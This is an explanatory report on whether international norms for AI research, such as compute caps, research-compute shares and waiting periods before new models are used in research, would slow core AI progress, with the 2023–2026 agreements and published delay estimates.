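# Whether International Norms for AI Research Slow Core Research, and What Safety Coordination Gains in Return

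## International norms for AI research and the question of their cost

An international norm for AI research is a shared rule of conduct, voluntary or binding, for AI developers in several countries. Enforcement means the inspections, penalties and other measures that deter developers from breaking such a norm. Most proposals for norms start from safety. Developers racing one another have a reason to skimp on testing and security, and a rule that applies to everyone lets each of them take care without falling behind. The usual objection is that the rules and their enforcement would also slow the research that makes AI systems more capable, and so delay any benefits to medicine, science and the economy.

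### Core research and its edges

The objection concerns core research, which means work on general methods, useful across many tasks, that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. It excludes building a product on top of an existing model, deployment (putting a model into users' hands), and the everyday use of a model by a bank or a school. The definition applies regardless of who does the work, so a doctoral student who finds a better way to train neural networks is doing core research, while an engineer at a leading laboratory who designs the chat window is not.

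A new training algorithm that reaches the same capability with half the compute is clearly core research, even if its inventor has tried it only on small models and no product uses it. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas.

A larger training run is harder to classify. If a company repeats last year's training method with ten times the compute, it may well produce a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, without developing a new method. Strictly speaking, that run is development. In practice the distinction is less clear. Some methods can be shown to work or fail only at large scale, so large runs also serve as experiments. Researchers may also use the finished model to do core research. It seems best to count a run as core research to the extent that it tests a method and to treat the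 rest as frontier development, while accepting that limits on frontier development will indirectly affect core research.

A medical application usually falls outside. A hospital that trains an existing model on its own scans to find tumours is applying known methods to one task. But work on an application can also produce new methods. In 2015 researchers in Freiburg designed a neural network called U-Net to trace cells in microscope images, and developers of image generators later built many of their leading systems around the same design. Nobody could have classified that project correctly when it began, which is a problem for any rule that requires classifying projects in advance.

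### From declarations to inspections

Norms differ in the consequences of ignoring them. Declarations are the weakest kind, in which governments state shared concerns and promise little that anyone could measure. Voluntary commitments are more specific, but the main penalty for breaking one is embarrassment. A binding treaty creates legal duties, though it may still lack inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest of these examples, with an international body whose inspectors visit chemical plants.

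A norm's place on this scale reflects how hard it is to break, but is a poor guide to how much research it would stop. A treaty with inspectors might require only prompt reports of accidents, while a nonbinding declaration might call for a complete halt. The cost of a norm depends on both how hard it is to break and how much research it would stop, and people who argue about "regulation" in general tend to confuse the two.

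### What exists in December 2026

Most international agreements on AI require little of their signatories. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious harm and that they should study the risk together, but it set no limits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has crossed it.

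The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty open to countries outside Europe, but it leaves most research and development outside its scope and relies on reports from governments. The European Union's AI Act, which is backed by fines, requires developers who offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast its developer may improve it.

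The newest company commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training as well as deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

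The accord comes closer to research than the Bletchley declaration did because its monitoring begins during training. It obliges companies to monitor their models but leaves them free to improve those models at any speed. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Trump's description of the pact as "morally binding" and notes its vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and called it only "a start". All six signatories are American companies, so the accord is, strictly speaking, a national norm and would become international only if developers elsewhere adopted it.

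The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI warnings. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Six days later, the two governments announced the channel at the end of a three-day summit in Washington that produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

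Details have been slow to follow. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said both leaders want a human involved before any major military operation begins, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump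 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings said its members also reached a consensus that week on the safe deployment and responsible use of AI, according to Stan (2026) in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*.

Nearly all international norms for AI deal with finished models. They cover how developers test them, how governments warn each other when one misbehaves, and what armies may do with them. None of these norms caps research compute, bans a line of research, or makes developers wait between models. Some proposals would, including a waiting period that Amodei has put forward, but no group of countries has adopted any of them.

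Some restraint on core research comes from outside international norms, including from companies that have chosen to hold back. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes a precautionary slowdown that Amodei announced in September and a decision by Sam Altman of OpenAI that month to dial back his company's development. A company can reverse such a decision whenever it likes, and the decision does not commit anyone else. American export controls probably restrain core research more than all the declarations and commitments described above, since compute is a main ingredient of AI research. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. In the same week, AsiaOne reported, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres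 that Chinese entities rent. But one country imposed these controls on a rival, so evidence about their effects applies only partly to a rule that both countries had accepted.

### The worry about cost since 2017

If no international norm limits research yet, the argument about cost is about proposals, and it has changed as they have. In 2017 researchers and executives endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a conference in California. One of them, on "race avoidance", called on teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, gathered reactions to this principle. People then were thinking mostly of the cost to whoever complied alone. Elon Musk said that competitors would crush a company that declined to race. Susan Craw, an AI professor, doubted that anyone could police cooperation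 except through people accepting the principle. Conn also asked how teams could review each other's work without giving away trade secrets. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE was more optimistic. He argued that companies that took time over safety standards would end up with better and more trusted products, so cutting corners would also reduce innovation.

The worry about cost grew in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the Asilomar conference, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause would have applied only to the largest systems, not to AI development in general. Tens of thousands of people signed. Critics raised two costs that had received little attention in 2017. Eric Schmidt,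 formerly Google's chief executive, said a pause would benefit China. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, said a moratorium would hold back better models that would help people in education and health care. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk, who had signed the letter, presented a new AI company that July.

By 2026, the people asking for international coordination were often AI researchers themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might rise faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Their request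 is more modest than the one in 2023. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately moderating how fast frontier capability rises. They do not call for a slowdown now, but they want one to be possible because they believe no company or country will slow down alone and nobody yet has the means to do it together.

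In September several chief executives went further and called for a slowdown. Both governments reacted badly, for different reasons. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, a feature that borrows the statement's title, reports Trump's view that slower development would let China catch up. After the Washington summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Days later he added that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). At APEC in November he acknowledged that the risks needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026), but vowed to oppose what he called "globalist" efforts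 to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026).

Beijing objected to the motive behind the calls for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the United States and the world, and Chinese officials took the calls for a slowdown as a move in the contest between the two countries. TechRadar quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Guo's statement did not rule out talks on safety, and at the Washington summit Xi said that AI development should always stay under human control. But that goal is compatible with almost any speed of research, and neither government has offered to slow its own. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to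 avoid a catastrophe and both prize AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Three questions in one

Much of this debate conflates questions that can have different answers. Whether norms slow core research at all is a factual question, and the answer is less obvious than either side tends to assume. An outside audit of the kind in the White House accord may take up staff time without delaying any experiments, while a limit on compute might delay a great many. A rule may also slow the developers who obey it while research elsewhere continues, or even speeds up as people and money move there.

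Knowing how much a rule slows core research does little to settle whether the slowdown is a cost. Trump and the employees who signed the July statement could agree on exactly how long a given rule would delay the next generation of models. Trump would still see the delay as wasting a lead, while the signatories might find it worthwhile because it would give time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The assessment should also include Ng's patients and pupils, who would wait longer for better systems, and anyone a badly controlled system might harm.

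It is unclear whether better-designed norms can reduce the delay. When he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The three test cases suggest one way this could happen. A rule that covers all AI work would burden the hospital with its tumour scans and improve safety little or not at all. A rule based only on compute would exempt the hospital and cover the large training run, but it would miss the new algorithm, which may raise capability as much as the run does.

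## What AI research progress depends on

AI research depends on compute, people, data and ideas, and increasingly on work done by AI systems. A rule slows core research by limiting researchers' access to any of these, and the length of the delay depends on how well they can manage with less.

### From an idea to a better model

Most improvements begin as an idea for changing the design of a neural network, the way developers train it or the data it learns from. A researcher, or an AI agent, writes the code and trains one small model with the change and another without it. If the change helps, the developer tests it on larger models, because a change that improves a small model may not help a large one. The developer then combines the changes that still work and uses a great deal of compute on a final training run. Customers get the finished model, and researchers use it to write the next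 round of code.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe this cycle mathematically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Capability depends on data, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Growth in that efficiency, called algorithmic progress, cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This progress comes from people, AI systems and experiments. By one estimate that the paper cites, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. A rule that covered only the final runs would therefore not have applied to most of that compute.

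Some of these inputs are much easier to observe than others. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint. The table draws on Scher's analysis.

| Input | What inspectors could look at | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Data centres, chips and the work running on them | Small clusters are easy to hide |
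| Human researchers | Employers, hiring, interviews | Estimates of how many people matter run from thousands to tens of millions |
| AI researchers | The chips they run on and the tasks they receive | They are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware |
| Data | Training data at known developers | Inspectors need access to a developer's systems |
| Ideas | Papers, research plans, code | An idea leaves no trace until someone records or tests it |

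Governments can limit chips and jobs directly. They can limit ideas only through the people who have them or the machines that test them.

### A simple law for the pace of research

A simple formula relates compute to the pace of algorithmic progress:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^elasticity

Research compute here means compute used for experiments. Research productivity covers everything else, including the number and skill of researchers, the help they get from AI, and the supply of good ideas. The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which the pace changes when research compute changes by 1% and everything else stays the same.

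Suppose a rule halves research compute. If the elasticity of research pace with respect to compute is 0.5, the pace falls to 0.5^0.5, or about 71%, of its old level, and a year's work takes about 17 months. If the elasticity is 1, the pace falls by half, and the same work takes two years.

The formula leaves out final training runs, which can raise capability even when methods don't improve. It also doesn't show changes in research productivity, which tends to fall as researchers use up the easy ideas, while better AI tools raise it.

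Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, where labour can be human or AI. Under this formula, halving research compute would slow progress by 27%, and a 76% increase in labour would cancel the effect. If AI tools keep making researchers more productive, progress under a fixed limit on experiments may soon be as fast as it was before the limit, though still slower than it would be without one.

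### How much compute ideas need

If researchers could find most improvements on a handful of chips, the elasticity would be low and a compute limit would barely slow research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations used in their pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection. For each innovation, he estimated how many arithmetic operations the original paper's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many of the innovations' experiments would have stayed within caps of different sizes.

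About half of the innovations needed no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training run would also have allowed about half. The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

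Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He may underestimate their effect, because he counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. He also had no access to the methods of closed developers such as OpenAI, and he left out the later stages of training, where developers teach models to reason and follow instructions. But he may also overestimate the effect, because he did not account for researchers under a cap wasting less compute and looking for ideas that need less of it. Barnett also found that the hardware used to develop an innovation roughly doubled each year. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap that would not have slowed research in 2020 might slow it by then.

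Counting innovations also gives each one equal weight, although a few have been worth far more than the rest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute individual improvements save by removing them from a small Transformer and recording how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes to see whether the savings grew with model size.

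The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a compute budget between larger models and more data, cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes made up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale so that successive savings add up.

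The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by 2023 standards, so the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models improve by trial and error and which has since become a major part of training. It also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted statistical models to data on past language models and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly, which is better evidence that the effect exists, though not of its size.

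Barnett's result and this one are compatible, because a tight cap on compute would probably leave plenty of new ideas but make it harder to tell which ones matter. Although inventing the Transformer took little compute, most of its value appeared only when developers trained much larger models. Someone could still have invented it under a limit of eight H100s, but researchers might have taken much longer to learn how good it was, since an important method can look modest in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to hold back both the discovery of such methods and the benefits from them.

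### Compute or labour as the bottleneck

Neither study measures the elasticity, which depends partly on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. People disagree about this. Tom Davidson summarises the debate in a 2025 post on whether compute bottlenecks would prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on at an ever faster rate.

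Some argue that more or better researchers can design experiments more carefully, choose more promising ideas and learn more from small tests. Others reply that somebody must eventually test the ideas at scale, and that thought can't substitute for the results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for an answer in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps labour for compute when their relative prices change. (It is a different quantity from the elasticity in the law above.) They wrote research effort as

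effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is research compute, L is labour, γ sets the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. At exactly 1, the formula becomes a simple power law like Greenblatt's.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily compute can replace researchers depends on how compute is measured. Using raw compute, they found an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and companies used far more of it per employee. But frontier models grew so much that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive even as each operation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead,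 σ was about zero. If so, extra researchers would add nothing unless they could also run more experiments.

The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, and they acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort the result. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

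The effect of a limit on compute depends heavily on whether σ is below or above 1, especially once AI adds a lot of research labour. If σ is below 1, the added labour makes experiments the scarce input and pushes the elasticity in the law up towards 1, so halving compute nearly halves the pace of progress. If σ is above 1, the elasticity falls towards zero, and a company with enough AI researchers could largely work around a limit on its experiments.

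### AI that speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence about automated AI research, in which AI systems do a large share of the work, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

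METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate of twice the pace is uncertain. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Success on tasks with clear answers may also be weak evidence of success on messier work. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026)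 notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have been better evidence about the elasticity than anything now public.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if AI did double the pace, it must have raised the output of research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability also depends on training compute, so if better methods account for the whole doubling, algorithmic progress must have sped up by perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this range to two to three times to allow for the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. The required increase grows as easy ideas run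 out, and Cotra's rough guess for late 2026 is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

Tadepalli thinks this gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's version of the law, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace of progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half and concludes that rules should restrict research compute. METR's finding is about training compute, so it does not by itself answer this point about compute for experiments.

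Anthropic's acceleration may instead be a one-time gain from reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's acceleration looks similar but came later, in late 2025. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more at that point. They disagree about what has kept the pace high since then. METR credits AI, but its reasons are redacted.

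In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But by late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

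The October report and METR's finding could both be right. Faster coding helps little if researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments, and two companies may have different bottlenecks. Even if research is accelerating, it may not keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September, before METR published, that progress would keep accelerating without additional people or compute if each one-point rise on a standard capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9% and rising.

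### Rules on people and rules on machines

Automated research matters most for rules that act on people, such as licences for frontier research or bans on certain kinds of work. These rules are attractive while human skill is scarce. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people in total are relevant to frontier research. Criminalising some of that research might cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level, though Scher calls this figure speculative.

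How well such a rule would work now depends on whether AI multiplies what each researcher can do or works without them. If it multiplies their output, removing half the researchers halves the labour, and with Greenblatt's exponents the pace falls by 32%, however good the tools are. If AI systems do 90% of the work on their own, removing half the researchers cuts total labour by only 5% and the pace by about 3%. Google DeepMind's figure of 88% suggests that people were still involved in most of its work in October 2026, so a rule on researchers would probably still have had a substantial effect there. That effect will shrink if AI systems need less supervision.

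AIs that do research also run on chips, so rules that limit compute slow progress more as research is automated. If people do all the labour, halving research compute affects only the experiments and slows progress by 27% on Greenblatt's exponents. If AI does all the labour, halving research compute halves both inputs, labour and experiment compute. Because the exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 add up to 1, the pace of progress also falls by half, as in the second case of the worked example.

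This holds only if the limit also covers the compute that runs AI researchers. If it covered only training runs and experiments, a developer could still use thousands more AI agents to choose and design the experiments the cap allowed. Even a complete cap would become less effective over time, because algorithmic progress lets the same chips run more capable AI researchers.

A regulator would also have to tell research apart from ordinary use, since the same model on the same chips might write training code for its developer one minute and answer a customer's question the next. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend running models for research.

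## Rules meant to slow research, and how much delay each would cause

Governments could deliberately slow core research in four main ways: cap the size of training runs, cap the compute that developers spend on improving models, make developers wait before using a new model in research, or restrict particular kinds of research regardless of compute. "Delay" here means how much later AI would reach some milestone under a rule than without it. Nobody has measured the delay from any of these rules. The available figures are forecasts, and most come from one group or from that group's model.

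### Caps on training runs

A cap on training runs limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that anyone may use to train one model. The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 was a loose cap of this kind, with GPT-4 as the limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much tighter cap as part of a draft treaty. They want nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe.

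Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released that August, took about 5 × 10^24. The cap would have ruled out both. It would stop work on new frontier models, but companies could keep running the models they already have. The hospital with its tumour scans could probably train its model without asking anyone.

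Much core research would also continue. Scher notes that about half of the innovations in Barnett's study took less than roughly 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which monitoring would begin. Researchers could keep finding improvements with that little compute, and each one would allow a more capable model within the cap. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued and held for larger models, after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that now takes 10^26. The rate would probably fall, because researchers could no longer test methods at the largest scales or use ever better models to help. But it would not fall to zero, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research on algorithms.

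In November 2026 Anthropic announced a much milder limit on its own training. It would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want an immediate pause in AI research, modelled the effect and estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

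A six-week delay has little effect because it applies to only one training run. Researchers can keep running experiments in the meantime, including on the idle chips, and the delayed run can use what they learn.

### Caps on research compute

A research compute cap, the kind of rule Tadepalli favours, limits the amount or share of a developer's compute that may be used to improve models. It covers experiments as well as final training runs. The most detailed proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), applies the cap to any computing that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training itself, and running AI agents that help with any of these.

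Larsen and Dean, who also work at the AI Futures Project, illustrate the idea with an invented company. It uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, such as safety work. After the change, capability research gets 19%, customers 51% and other research 11%. The company still uses its chips, so the rule may make existing models cheaper or easier for Ng's patients and pupils to get, even as it delays better ones.

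They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, though they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal. The simple law for the pace of research gives a similar figure. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% would cut research compute by about 77%. On Greenblatt's exponents, if research labour stayed the same, research would slow to about 52% of its old pace, and a year's work would take 23 months. If AI did all the research labour, the cap would reduce labour too, and the same work would take more than four years.

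That calculation holds total compute constant, but AI companies keep buying chips. Under a 15% cap, the invented company would regain its old amount of research compute once its total compute had grown a little more than fourfold. A cap on the share therefore loses its effect over time unless the regulator keeps lowering it. Capping the absolute amount of research compute would avoid this problem.

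Deciding what counts as capability research is a harder problem. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define it crisply and that there are many edge cases. Under their broad definition, safety researchers whose work also improves a model would have to compete for the capped compute. A narrower definition would exempt them but would give developers a reason to label capability work as safety work. Even serving customers can count as research, since developers train later models on some of the conversations. For this reason, the cap covers a small part of the compute that the invented company uses to serve customers.

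In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested reaching a similar result by setting minimum shares of compute for certain uses. Developers might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would only have to check whether the developer had published a project, not judge whether it was really about safety. Raising the customers' share to 100% would completely pause work on improving models, which they propose as a stopgap.

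The customer minimum accounts for much of the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, giving safety research more compute delays new capabilities only if the company takes that compute from capability research rather than from customers. A rule that set a minimum only for safety could therefore leave core research untouched, because the company could take the compute from its customers.

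### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days initially, and would let a qualified government agency lengthen the period substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor, which builds its own, without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to using AI models to write code for filtering data, as AI companies have done for years. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

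A regulator would have to decide what the wait blocks and when it starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (LessWrong user annawang, 2026) proposes starting the wait when the developer files a digital fingerprint of a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, with an auditor. Until the wait ends, the developer could keep training the checkpoint but otherwise use it only for safety testing. The proposal allows training to continue because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one delayed the next. They would also accumulate untried improvements to their methods, which they could apply all at once when the wait ended.

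A waiting period has a limited effect mainly because researchers still have the previous model. If AI assistance were improving fast enough to double the speed of research every year, research with a model that is 60 days behind would go about 11% more slowly than with the newest one. If the speed were doubling every 60 days, the same wait would cut it in half. A waiting period therefore causes little delay while models improve gradually, but much more if AI research accelerates sharply.

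The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for waiting periods and the other measures, along with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
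| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
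| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% research compute cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The delay to the later milestones is longer than the wait because researchers with a slightly older model take longer to produce the next one, which then faces a wait of its own. But the delay grows more slowly than the wait. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait is about 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait but produces a delay only 3.4 times as long.

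Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and they rest on assumptions he calls generous. He assumes that the 60–90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might be able to improve its research assistant in many small steps without triggering a wait. The 14-day figures depend on developers following the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has committed only to an experiment.

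The two sets of estimates agree closely. Gould and Bostock's 126 days is a little over four months, which falls within Lifland's range for a different but related milestone. The agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's own model, so it is weak support for the estimates. If that model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, or how well AI labour can make up for missing experiments, both sets of estimates will be wrong. Independent evidence would have to come from a model built on different assumptions, or from experience. Anthropic's experiment could provide some if the company recorded how much its researchers achieved with the older model and published the results.

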